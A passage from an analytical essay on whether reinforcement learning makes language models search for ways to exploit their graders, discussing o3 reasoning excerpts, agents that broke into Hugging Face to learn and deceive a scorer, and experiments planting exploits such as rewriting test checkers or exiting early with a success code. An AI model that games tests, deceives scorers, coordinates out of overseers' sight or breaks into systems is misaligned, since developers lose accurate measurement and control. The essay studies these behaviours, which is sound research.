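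Even this test is limited, because a policy could learn a more detailed rule that covers such exceptions. Gwern's example of the two levers showed that a simple enough search behaves the same as a good enough rule.

### Four excerpts from o3's reasoning

The metagaming study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya includes short excerpts from the late o3 snapshot's chain of thought. This section compares four of them with the definition.

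| Subject of the reasoning | Candidates | Evaluation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code despite an instruction not to | Run it or obey | A monitor would see the code run | Obeys |
| A workaround for an impossible coding task | The workaround only | Hidden tests might catch it | Not shown |
| A copy of private survey answers for a safety board | A true copy or an altered one | A hidden evaluation might compare the copies and penalise changes | Not shown |
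| How a logging task computes its score | No log entries, only theories about the scoring | None | Not shown |

Only the reasoning about running code has all three parts. It began with the claim that nobody could know, and the model obeyed once it predicted that a monitor would see the code. Selection by evaluation should look like this. But the model considered only two options, and it predicted what a monitor would see instead of a score.

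The alternatives the model considers in the logging excerpt are theories about how the task is scored, not competing log entries, so they don't make the excerpt a search. A policy could consider a dozen such theories and then write the only entry it ever had in mind. In the survey test, the researchers measured a growing range of hypotheses about reward, but for the same reason this doesn't show that the model was comparing more answers.

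In another excerpt from the survey test, the model writes that it must decide what to tell the board "to maximize final reward", and that it should give whichever answer will be marked correct. The excerpt doesn't show the model using this rule to compare answers, and a model can state such a rule and then answer from habit.

The excerpts are hand-picked and heavily cut, so a missing part proves little. Even a complete written comparison would not show that the model had searched, because a model can write reasons for a choice it was going to make anyway. In the LessWrong discussion of the study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, Schoen describes the snapshot performing "mental gymnastics" in alignment tests. Capabilities training had left it inclined towards certain actions, and it would often find a way to interpret the developers as wanting the misaligned one. If the inclination came first,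 the written reasoning about what developers wanted was a rationalization and did not select the action.

Longer transcripts can be even harder to interpret. In one, the model has to say whether a question is part of a process developers use to oversee its behaviour, and it reasons at length before answering incorrectly. Nostalgebraist criticised the researchers' use of this transcript in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, and Schoen replied there that they had included it because the reasoning was too tangled for a simple explanation.

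Researchers could test whether a model's written evaluation affects its choice by editing the evaluation. They could stop the model after it writes that a monitor will see the code, change the sentence to say that nobody will, and let the model continue. If the model then ran the code, the evaluation was guiding its choice, but if it still obeyed and didn't run the code, the evaluation probably had no effect.

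### Gwern and Turner on planning

If some policies do search, it matters whether reinforcement learning tends to produce them. Gwern argues that it does, because planning pays.

The argument arose over an imagined training scheme for stamp-collecting agents. A hundred agents learn in parallel by gradient descent, with weight updates every 10 days. Every 50 days, copies of the 50 best performers replace the 50 worst. One commenter thought this would produce agents that repeat whatever led to stamps in the past. Gwern replied that such agents would lose out to agents that plan. When the world changes, a planner can foresee that an old behaviour will stop working, while an agent that only looks backward keeps losing stamps until training corrects it.

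The commenter answered that planning wins only under three conditions. The planner's internal model must be accurate enough that it doesn't keep choosing actions it has overrated. Nothing in the environment must be exploiting the model's errors. And no simpler policy can do as well with the same amount of computation and be easier to find in training. Gwern thought the first two conditions were no harder for planners to meet than for other agents, which also misjudge actions and get exploited. On the third, Gwern objected that nobody had mentioned a limit on computation, and added that the Go programs that plan outperform every model-free one Gwern knew of.

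For language models, the condition about simpler policies probably matters most. If the same judge grades every task and has one fixed weakness, a habit that exploits the weakness is enough, and deliberating about the judge only makes the response longer. No single habit is enough when graders differ from task to task and the policy has to infer each one from clues. Gwern's argument is therefore stronger for models trained in many different environments than for the small models that Lyu and colleagues trained against one judge at a time.

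Gwern and Turner also disagree about what a planner aims at. Their main example is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Like AlphaGo, it searches a tree of possible moves and uses a trained network to judge the positions where the search stops before the game ends.

Turner holds that reward is a system's target if most of the system's optimization comes from explicit search on the reward itself. Turner says AlphaZero doesn't meet this condition because its search relies on the network's estimates. The network learned those estimates from past rewards, but they may track something that merely accompanied reward, such as winning, capturing pieces or "something stranger".

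Gwern replies that the network is only a cache for the search, storing results that the search would otherwise have to recompute. With enough time, the search reaches the actual ends of games, where the rules determine the result, and errors in the network's estimates no longer matter. Gwern compares this to adding a cache to a function, which doesn't change what the function computes. Gwern also points out that tree-search programs give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, and take large risks when they are behind, because the search counts only wins and losses and ignores the margin.

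Much of what Turner and Gwern argue is compatible. Turner doesn't deny that trained systems can plan, and both agree that a search scored directly by the reward has reward as its target. Gwern's claim that training favours planners could be true along with everything Turner says about targets. Evolution fits both views. Gwern describes it as a simple model-free process that produced more sophisticated learners, and the humans it produced plan mostly for things other than reproductive fitness.

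Gwern and Turner disagree about AlphaZero, partly because they ask different questions. Gwern describes what the search would converge on with unlimited time, while Turner describes what determines the moves it makes. No computer can search chess from the opening to every possible ending, so in practice the estimates matter. Gwern's examples are good evidence that such programs don't pursue a crude substitute for winning, like capturing pieces. But the examples can't show that a program pursues reward rather than winning, because in these games the reward is for winning.

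AlphaZero searches with the actual rules of the game, including the rule that decides who won, so more search brings it closer to the true reward. The bug-fixing model, by contrast, can run whatever tests it has found but normally can't consult the judge that will rate its patch. It relies on its own model of the judge, and thinking longer doesn't necessarily correct its mistakes about the judge. By Turner's standard, this policy would not be optimizing the reward. The fourth premise could still hold, because it requires only a search against the policy's model of its grader.

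### A game-playing network that learned to plan

The general claim that model-free training can produce a planner now has empirical support. Researchers have found planning inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

The networks use a design called DRC, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019. It passes information through the same layers several times before each move and has no built-in game simulator or search procedure. DRC networks solve more levels when they get extra time before moving, which suggests planning but could have other causes.

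Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such a network. They counted it as planning if it formed plans and evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influenced its actions. For each square of the grid, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's activations whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than ones that saw only the board, and the directions they predicted usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

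The researchers could also watch the network form these routes, extending several at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels it began with an obvious route, found it blocked and changed to a longer one. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before playing, the plans they read from it predicted its actions better.

To test whether the plans had any effect, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short one. They then altered its activations to represent the long route instead. When the route was for the player, the network followed the long one and solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they altered. When the route was for a box, it did so in 56% to 81% of attempts. Altering the activations in random directions worked much less often.

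Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the procedure to individual weights in another DRC network. In certain parts of its memory, a high value at a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. Some connections extend a path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it so that an alternative can emerge. When two paths compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the one with the higher value wins.

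This closely fits the definition of search. The competing paths are candidates, the values evaluate them, and the suppression selects one. In a level with two equally good paths, both were active at first, and one took over within two steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two paths, both stayed active. The researchers also got a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level by strengthening the connections that lengthen paths.

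However, the network's search doesn't evaluate paths by the training reward. In training, each step reduced the reward by 0.1, so longer solutions received less. The values the network uses to choose between paths don't account for length. It usually picks shorter paths only because they connect a box to a target sooner and so get established first. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. They call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning, and note that its goal differs slightly from the reward it was trained on.

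The result supports both Gwern and Turner. Model-free training produced a planner, as Gwern expected it could, and that planner evaluates plans by something that usually accompanies reward, as Turner expected.

The Sokoban result is much weaker evidence that language models plan against their graders. A Sokoban network plans over visible boxes and walls. Its reward follows from the boxes' positions, so it doesn't need to model its grader or the grader's possible mistakes. Sokoban is also hard to solve without looking ahead, whereas a policy may need only a rule such as "judges like long comments" to score well. The DRC design suits the game unusually well because each part of its memory corresponds to a square of the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn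 to plan in an ordinary environment.

A comparable finding for the fourth premise would show that a language model internally represents two candidate patches, each with a predicted rating, and that intervening on one rating changes which patch the model submits. Anthropic's steering experiment on Mythos 5 changed how strongly the model represented a grader, but did not change a predicted rating for any particular output.

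### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

The behavioural evidence comes closer to supporting the premise. OpenAI reported that later snapshots of o3 searched their environments for a grader more often than early ones. This is a search for information, and it doesn't show how the model would use what it found. A model that finds the grading script may compare several solutions against it or just copy the string that the script checks for.

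A much larger example came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which each agent must use a specified vulnerability to obtain a secret string, called a flag. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

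Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents were trying to do. Wijk and Cotra work at METR. The three found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

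By then the agents could already produce the flags without using the vulnerabilities. They held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent much of their effort trying to find out how this scorer worked and how to deceive it, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. But OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, and an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting its flag.

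The investigators used an AI agent to classify the motives of 100 of the agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to separate.

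An agent's wanting to know how a scorer works is good evidence that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader, but it isn't evidence of search. Establishing search requires looking at how individual agents made decisions.

One agent was about to submit its answer and considered interfering with the scoring process as well. It judged that the answer alone would very probably be accepted. It estimated that interfering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might spoil the submission in more than 20%, and it decided against interfering. The agent compared two options by how it expected the scorer to respond and acted on the comparison. This is a clearer case of internal search than any of the o3 excerpts, although the agent may have made up the percentages to support a decision it already favoured.

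Another agent, which became a coordinator, considered many ways to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues group these into replacing the program under attack, falsifying the records, and tampering with the grading. The coordinator needed a method that would make a flag look properly obtained and hide that an agent had seen it earlier. It assigned other agents to investigate the possibilities, and they assigned work to still others.

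This was certainly a search, but not only an internal one. Hundreds of agents generated and tested ideas, and some of their evidence came from the real scoring process instead of predictions about it. Several agents risked or gave up their chance of passing to send back information about that process. A group that works this way can correct some of its mistakes about the grader, which a policy thinking alone cannot do. This group still didn't discover that it could simply submit the flags.

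Many decisions to join the attack don't look like search. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often had no clear idea how joining would help them and did so in the hope of finding something interesting. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined quickly, and many took up whatever work was under way without much deliberation. Some wrote that they were helping their peers although it would do nothing for their own task. An agent that compared its options only by its own expected score would not have done that unless it thought its score was already lost, as some agents did.

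The conditions were also unusual. Agents with impossible tasks had strong reason to look for other ways to pass, and some had budgets that let them continue for days. The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. However, OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, so the behaviour was not confined to tests.

### How many plans a policy considers

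The agent that considered interfering with its scorer compared only two options, far fewer than an argmax search would. If agents typically compare only two or three, internal search might add little pressure on the grader.

Turner uses this point to argue that argmax is a bad model of thinking. Turner reports considering at most three plans in most planning sessions, whether planning a trip to the store or a piece of writing. Most of the selection happens before any comparison, through the habits of thought that bring those plans to mind. One critic asked whether a thinker who rules out most possibilities isn't still taking the argmax of the rest, and still at risk of finding a plan that only seems good. Turner agreed there is some risk and asked how large it is.

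The alignment researcher Rohin Shah answered that considering only a few plans does not by itself make an agent safer. The plans are presumably not random, so safety depends on how the agent generated them.

Suppose a policy drafts three answers in its usual way and submits the one it expects to score highest. The chance that the one-in-a-billion exploit is among the three is about three in a billion. Now suppose the policy first thinks about the grader's weaknesses, and that this raises the chance of the exploit to one in ten for each draft. The chance that at least one of the three contains it is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Choosing among three drafts can at most triple an output's probability, whereas thinking about the grader beforehand increased the exploit's probability per draft a hundred millionfold in this example.

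Shah is therefore right that considering only a small number of candidates is no protection. This doesn't refute Turner's description, since Turner also thinks most of the work goes into generating plans. They disagree about what that process is likely to be like. Turner expects a reflective agent to avoid ideas that would trick its own judgment, because following them would defeat its purposes. Shah doubts that training will reliably give the agent the right purposes. A policy that wants a high rating from somebody else's judge is a harder case for Turner, because fooling that judge doesn't defeat the policy's purpose.

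Local shaping and search can both contribute to what a language model writes. Reinforcement makes some kinds of draft more likely, including kinds that exploited earlier graders. Reasoning about the current grader changes which of these kinds the model considers, and the model then compares them and picks one. A policy with well-trained habits and good information about its grader may write the exploit in its first draft, in which case comparing drafts would not improve the result.

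One-step inference can thus exploit a grader more than a narrow search does. Knowing whether a policy searches is important for understanding how it works, but is a poor guide to how badly it could exploit its grader.

Researchers could measure the two contributions separately by giving some copies of a model, but not others, accurate information about a flaw in the grader. They would then collect each copy's first drafts and final submissions. If the informed copies used the exploit much more often in their first drafts, the information changed what they thought of. If the first drafts were alike and only the submissions differed, the informed copies found the exploit by comparing or revising their drafts.

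## Whether training strengthens the search as models become more capable

The fifth premise is that training and growing capability strengthen the search. If a policy that thinks about its grader sometimes finds an exploit, reinforcement should make that thinking more common, and a more capable model should be better at it. The evidence from single training runs is considerably better than the evidence from comparing models of differing capability.

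### From one in a billion to one in a thousand

In the earlier example, normal answers score 0.7 and the exploit scores 1.0. A policy with no information about its grader writes the exploit once in a billion attempts, so a million samples will almost certainly not include it.

Suppose instead that the policy considers the grader in 1% of its attempts and finds the exploit in 10% of those. The exploit's probability is then 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so a million samples contain about a thousand cases for training to reinforce. The average push towards the exploit rises from 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 3 × 10⁻⁴, a millionfold increase, although the update rule is the same.

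Considering the grader and finding the exploit can be treated as separate choices, each with its own preference. Among attempts that consider the grader, a tenth find the exploit and score 1.0, and the rest score 0.7, for an average of 0.73. Other attempts score 0.70. Training's push toward considering the grader is therefore about 0.01 × 0.03, or 0.0003. Its push toward finding the exploit once an attempt considers the grader is 0.01 × 0.1 × (1.0 − 0.73), or 0.00027.

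As either habit grows, the push on the other grows too, creating a loop. Once the policy considers the grader in 10% of attempts and finds the exploit in half of those, the first push is about 45 times its original size and the second about 28 times. The loop slows down when nearly every attempt contains the exploit, because those attempts then score little above average.

Training can also weaken the search, because thinking about the grader leaves less time for fixing the bug. For example, attempts that ignore the grader might score 0.7, while attempts that look for an exploit score 1 if they find it and 0.65 if they don't. If the policy finds the exploit 10% of the time, attempts that look for it average 0.685, and training makes them rarer. If it finds the exploit 20% of the time, they average 0.72, and training makes them more common. A modest gain in capability could therefore determine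 whether a policy learns to look for exploits.

A policy's success rate also depends on the clues it gets. In one environment from *SimHack* (2026), a paper on predicting reward hacking before training, the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the code but never shows that function. The policy can write its own run_tests(), and the environment will run that version and give full reward if it passes. Blind sampling might rarely produce such a function, since the prompt doesn't ask for one, but a policy that reasons about how its code will be tested could write one on its first attempt.

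### What gets reinforced

A policy gradient makes everything in an above-average sample more likely, including the written reasoning. When a policy reasons about its grader, finds an exploit and scores well, the update may strengthen the exploit, the reasoning that led to it, or both.

If training mainly reinforces the exploit, the policy will eventually produce it without reasoning about the grader. Reasoning would have found the exploit and local shaping would have made it habitual, with no lasting increase in search. If training reinforces the reasoning, the policy becomes more likely to look for weaknesses in graders it has not encountered, as the fifth premise requires.

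Whether training strengthens the search probably depends on how varied the training is. Because all tasks share the same weights, training most reinforces whatever the rewarded samples have in common. Training against one flawed grader therefore mostly reinforces the exploit that works on it, while training against hundreds of graders with different flaws mostly reinforces the practice of asking how the work will be scored.

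### Turner's concession

In 2022 Turner doubted that this loop could start. Reward reinforces the computations that lead to it, so reward-seeking would probably have to appear early in training to become an agent's main goal. But at that stage, an agent would not know what reward was. Turner compared this to people, who come to value friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

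Turner withdrew the argument in December 2025. Language models have already learned about reward and reward optimization when reinforcement learning begins, so they may already produce thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner admits to missing this in 2022 for lack of a deep understanding of language models, and to thinking mostly about robots that learn from scratch.

Turner still doubts that ordinary reinforcement learning will make a model prefer reward to a finished task. A companion prediction concerns where such a preference would come from. To refute it, researchers would have to show that a model has this preference and that it didn't come from imitating stories about AI, for instance by replicating the result in a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI.

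The concession supports much of the fifth premise, because a policy can get steadily better at working out what its grader rewards without ever preferring reward to a finished task. One reply to Turner describes o3 as roughly such a policy. On this account, o3 wants to "solve the task" and will do strange new things that training never rewarded if they fit its idea of solving it, and that idea is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended.

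### Planting exploits before training

If the loop depends on the policy sometimes thinking of an exploit, telling the policy about exploits beforehand should help start it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind in November 2025. They told models about certain exploits, in the prompt or through invented documents, and then trained them in the company's own coding environments, where those exploits worked. Models that learned to use the exploits also began to misbehave in unrelated tests.

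Outsiders could not examine Anthropic's models or environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI repeated the experiment with open ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used three exploits. The model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or add a file that changed the test report to "passed".

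In the document-based version, four models were trained on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts describing these exploits. After some ordinary instruction training, they were trained with reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems, with no mention of the exploits in the prompt. Both Olmo models reliably learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI had already trained for release, did not. When the prompt described the exploits along with a request not to use them, all four models learned to cheat in most of the training configurations.

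The documents had taught the models about the exploits but mostly hadn't made them more inclined to cheat before reinforcement learning began. The researchers also had to encourage exploration by allowing more attempts per problem and larger increases in the probability of unlikely outputs. So knowledge of an exploit helps only if the policy acts on it often enough for training to reinforce it. The GPT-OSS models may have known about the exploits and almost never tried them.

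Golechha and colleagues also found that the larger Olmo model learned to cheat both with and without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Without the penalty, it wrote openly about the exploit, but with the penalty, its chain of thought described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The researchers suspect that the model trained with the penalty had memorised the exploit to a greater degree. If so, training had taught it to cheat without reasoning about the exploit. It may instead have kept reasoning about the exploit without writing the reasoning down.

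A second replication, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), tested whether documents approving of reward hacking would prevent the wider misbehaviour, and also measured how quickly models learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, then gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Nearly every run with the documents was cheating after 10 to 15 steps, sooner and more reliably than runs without them.

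Every run that learned to cheat, with or without the documents, ended with a cheating rate of about 100%. Once every attempt in a group uses the exploit, all the scores are equal, so the model stops updating, as expected from the loop. The documents therefore affected how soon and how reliably the loop started, but had little effect on the final cheating rate. Jose and Stastny can't separate the effect of knowing about the exploits from the effect of approving of them, because the documents supplied both.

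### How few examples are enough

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest numbers on seeding, using a much simpler task. Models are given an arithmetic puzzle in which they combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The puzzle is in one file and the program that checks the answer is in another, and the model can edit both. Instead of writing a correct expression, a model can cheat by changing the puzzle or making the checker accept anything.

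Of eight models, only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the check, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but two, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached cheating rates above 96%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

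A follow-up with three small models used 2,000 fine-tuning examples in every case and varied the share that contained cheating. Cheating began soonest when the share was 10% or 20% and latest when it was 5%. Since the amount of fine-tuning was constant, the difference must come from the share of cheating examples.

These results fit local shaping well. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the checker, the method it had picked up from the examples. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement alone, instead changed the target to a number it could reach. Each model settled on a method that was within easy reach. (Both methods earn full reward, so even a policy that compared them would have had no reason to switch.)

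However, Khalifa and colleagues found that the cheating spread to ordinary programming problems, where models could copy expected values from the visible tests into their code. Training had apparently strengthened something broader than editing one particular file. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a similar spread from mild exploits to ones that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The models may have become better at finding exploits, or they may have become more willing to use obvious ones. Only an improvement in finding exploits would support the fifth premise.

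### A reward hacker trained on honest answers

If reasoning about the grader contributes to cheating on its own, strengthening that reasoning should increase cheating even when every training example ends honestly. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the incorrect one. They used a system prompt to urge it to do so and warn that it would not be rewarded otherwise. The model cheated in 28% of its answers. The researchers discarded those answers, checked the rest by hand, and kept 146 honest solutions along with the reasoning that preceded them.

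They then fine-tuned the model on the honest solutions without the prompt that had urged it to cheat. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated significantly more than before. When they kept the prompt during fine-tuning, the model cheated less, as one would expect from training on honest answers.

The likely cause is the reasoning. It mentioned the tests in half of the retained solutions, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model considered building a workaround for the incorrect tests, then decided to implement the correct logic first. Fine-tuning made the model reason this way more often when nothing had prompted it, and on new problems this reasoning sometimes led it to write a special case.

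The team did not train a model on the same solutions with the reasoning removed, which would have tested this explanation directly. When they trained other OpenAI models on the data, cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before this training. Perhaps those two models already thought about the tests so much that the honest endings were the main thing left to learn. In every model, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it.

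Turner thinks the result supports the view that reward reinforces the computations behind an answer as well as the answer itself. One commenter separates this into two claims. Training on a written line of reasoning fairly clearly makes a model use that reasoning more. Whether it also strengthens the internal computation that originally produced the text is less clear, because an update tends to make whatever change most easily reproduces the same words. The experiment supports the first claim but provides little evidence about the second.

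The experiment also does not show that ordinary reinforcement learning would have the same effect. The misleading prompt put thoughts about passing tests into the data, and fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce them whether or not they had helped. A policy gradient would strengthen such thoughts on average only if the attempts containing them scored better than the rest. Azarbal and colleagues say that their method is almost certainly not the reason current frontier models cheat. They warn, however, that if some training procedure makes a model think more about reward hacking, cheating may increase even when the grader catches every exploit.

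### The selection argument

Mallen and Shlegeris argued in December 2025 that researchers can predict a model's motives by asking what training selects for. One of them restated and qualified the argument in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. A trained model contains many *cognitive patterns*, meaning parts of its thinking that influence its actions. Training preserves and strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions, so a pattern that is good at causing its own selection is more likely to influence the finished model.

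Three types of pattern do this especially well. *Fitness-seekers* aim to be selected, or to get something close to selection, such as reward. *Schemers* have a different long-term goal and score well so that training will leave them in a position to pursue it. *Kludges* are collections of narrower aims that happened to be rewarded in training, such as hard-coding test answers and flattering users.

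In the bug-fixing example, a fitness-seeker would try to work out what the judge likes, and a kludge would write long comments because long comments have always scored well. If both are perfectly adapted to the training tasks, they write the same patches, so training favours neither. The argument therefore supports the claim that training favours whatever scores well, but it does not by itself show that training favours search.

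Changes in the grader could break the tie between the kludge and the fitness-seeker. If the company replaces its judge with one that penalizes long comments, the kludge loses reward until further training corrects it, while the fitness-seeker can adapt as soon as it detects the change. This resembles Gwern's argument that planning outperforms habit in a changing world, and it has the same weakness, since a kludge with enough separate rules could handle all the graders a company actually uses.

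OpenAI's metagaming study suggests that large amounts of reinforcement learning may tend to select for reasoning about oversight and feedback in any sufficiently capable model, because such reasoning is so widely useful for earning reward. This is a hypothesis, though the growth of metagaming in o3 is what we would expect if it were true.

The selection argument also describes where training would end up if it worked perfectly. But a pattern can't cause its own selection until the policy produces it, and sampled training may never reach the best-adapted pattern, just as it may never reach a one-in-a-billion exploit. The restatement adds that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them, which could matter more than selection.

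### Metagaming without successful exploits

The o3 run is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the loop. Metagaming rose substantially, but OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking in any of the training environments over the same period. If exploits rarely succeeded, they can't have been the main source of reward for thinking about the grader.

One possible explanation is that thinking about the grader helped with honest work. A programmer who expects hidden tests handles unusual inputs more carefully. Suppose considering the grader never reveals an exploit but raises the score of an honest answer from 0.70 to 0.73. The average advantage is then the same as in the one-in-a-billion example, so training would strengthen the habit just as quickly, with the same push of about 0.0003. No monitor for reward hacking would detect a problem.

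The monitoring may also have missed some exploits, or the thoughts about graders may have increased alongside some other change that training rewarded. The published results don't distinguish among these explanations.

If reasoning about the grader helps with honest work, fixing exploits one at a time won't stop that reasoning from growing. A model could learn from sound graders to consider how its work will be scored, and later apply the habit to a flawed one. Reasoning about graders increased during the o3 run, and Højmark and colleagues found that the model's behaviour also came to depend more on what it believed graders would reward. Neither result shows that o3 carried the habit from sound graders to flawed ones, became better at finding exploits, or compared more options before choosing one.

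### Cheating rates across models

The strongest models don't cheat the most, as they would if greater capability led directly to more exploitation. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from a test of 25 scenarios in which an AI agent could cheat. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

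| Model | Developer | Share of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports that the rate at which models try to cheat does not consistently rise or fall with capability. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to obtain a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system, and the rules limit what it may attack. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI concludes that a developer's training methods, including its alignment training, have a large influence on how often its models try to cheat.

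Gray Swan also points to training. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the company as saying that rewarding a model for passing checks can teach it to pass them without doing the work. Two developers with equally capable models could get very different results if one has better graders or trains more heavily against cheating.

These rates are good evidence that more capable models do not inevitably cheat more. They are weaker evidence against the fifth premise, because a cheating rate depends on both how well a model finds exploits and how willing it is to use them. A model could become much better at finding exploits while its developer trains it not to use them. Understanding what users want does not guarantee that a model will not cheat. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models cheated even though they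 showed they knew users would not want it, and that they disavowed such strategies when asked.

A cheating rate counts attempts without measuring how serious they are. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model kept looking for another way, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A cheating rate would count it as one attempt, the same as looking up a solution online. AISI warns that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are more damaging and harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often.

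### Whether models cheat less because they recognise the test

Low cheating rates might only show that the newest models are better at spotting tests, a reasonable concern given how often Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. When OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* cautions that the models' growing ability to recognise evaluations may have distorted these results.

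But a model that recognises a test may still cheat. The agents that broke into Hugging Face knew they were taking a benchmark, and many joined the attack because of what they believed about the scorer. Recognising a test reduces cheating only if the model also concludes that the test penalises it. In the cybersecurity tests, where the stated aim is to obtain the string, a model could easily conclude the opposite.

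GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour also counts against a simple version of the objection. It cheated often in METR's tests but hardly ever in nostalgebraist's everyday use. If recognising a test made it behave better, we would expect the opposite. However, the evidence from everyday use is one person's informal experience, and newer models may react differently.

If Astra avoids cheating because it has worked out what Gray Swan's scenarios reward, its 0.8% cheating rate reflects skill at predicting graders and would support the fifth premise, despite looking like a counterexample. If OpenAI has instead trained it to prefer doing the task properly, the low rate shows that developers can keep the loop from ending in exploits. To find out which is true, researchers would have to observe how Astra behaves when it has good reason to think the grader cannot detect cheating.

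## Searching against a believed grader and the case for robust graders

A policy that searches for a high score can usually rely only on its own beliefs about the grader. The sixth premise is that those beliefs are accurate enough to stand in for the real grader.

### What a mistaken belief costs

Suppose the bug-fixing model considers 1,000 patches, predicts the judge's rating for each and submits the one with the highest prediction. Assume that predicted and real ratings both follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The winning patch's predicted rating will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average prediction. Because the correlation is 0.5, its real rating will on average be only half as far above the mean, at about 1.6 standard deviations.

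A search that could consult the real judge would do as well with about 12 patches, so the policy's mistakes about the judge waste most of its search. If the policy considered a million patches instead of 1,000, it would still only match a search with the real judge over about 80. If it considered 1,000 but the correlation rose to 0.9, it would match one over more than 300. In this example, learning more about the judge helps much more than considering more patches.

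The drop from 3.2 to 1.6 is an example of the *optimizer's curse*. The highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high, and this tendency gets stronger as the number of options grows.

The correlation does not show whether the policy is exploiting the judge. Suppose half of the variation in the judge's ratings reflects code quality and the other half comes from unrelated errors. If a policy predicts quality perfectly but knows nothing about the errors, its predictions have a correlation of about 0.71 with the judge's ratings. The judge gives the patch this policy ranks highest out of 1,000 a rating of about 2.3, entirely because the code is better. A policy that predicts the errors perfectly but ignores quality would have the same correlation and get the same rating, even though its code would be of average quality. Only knowledge of the errors puts the kind of pressure on the grader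 that the strong conclusion describes.

Real exploits don't follow a normal distribution, and a policy can know almost everything about one or almost nothing. A model that finds the grading script and reads which string the script checks for knows that part of its grader almost perfectly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, by contrast, were trying to deceive a kind of scorer that OpenAI wasn't using.

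### How reward corrects the belief

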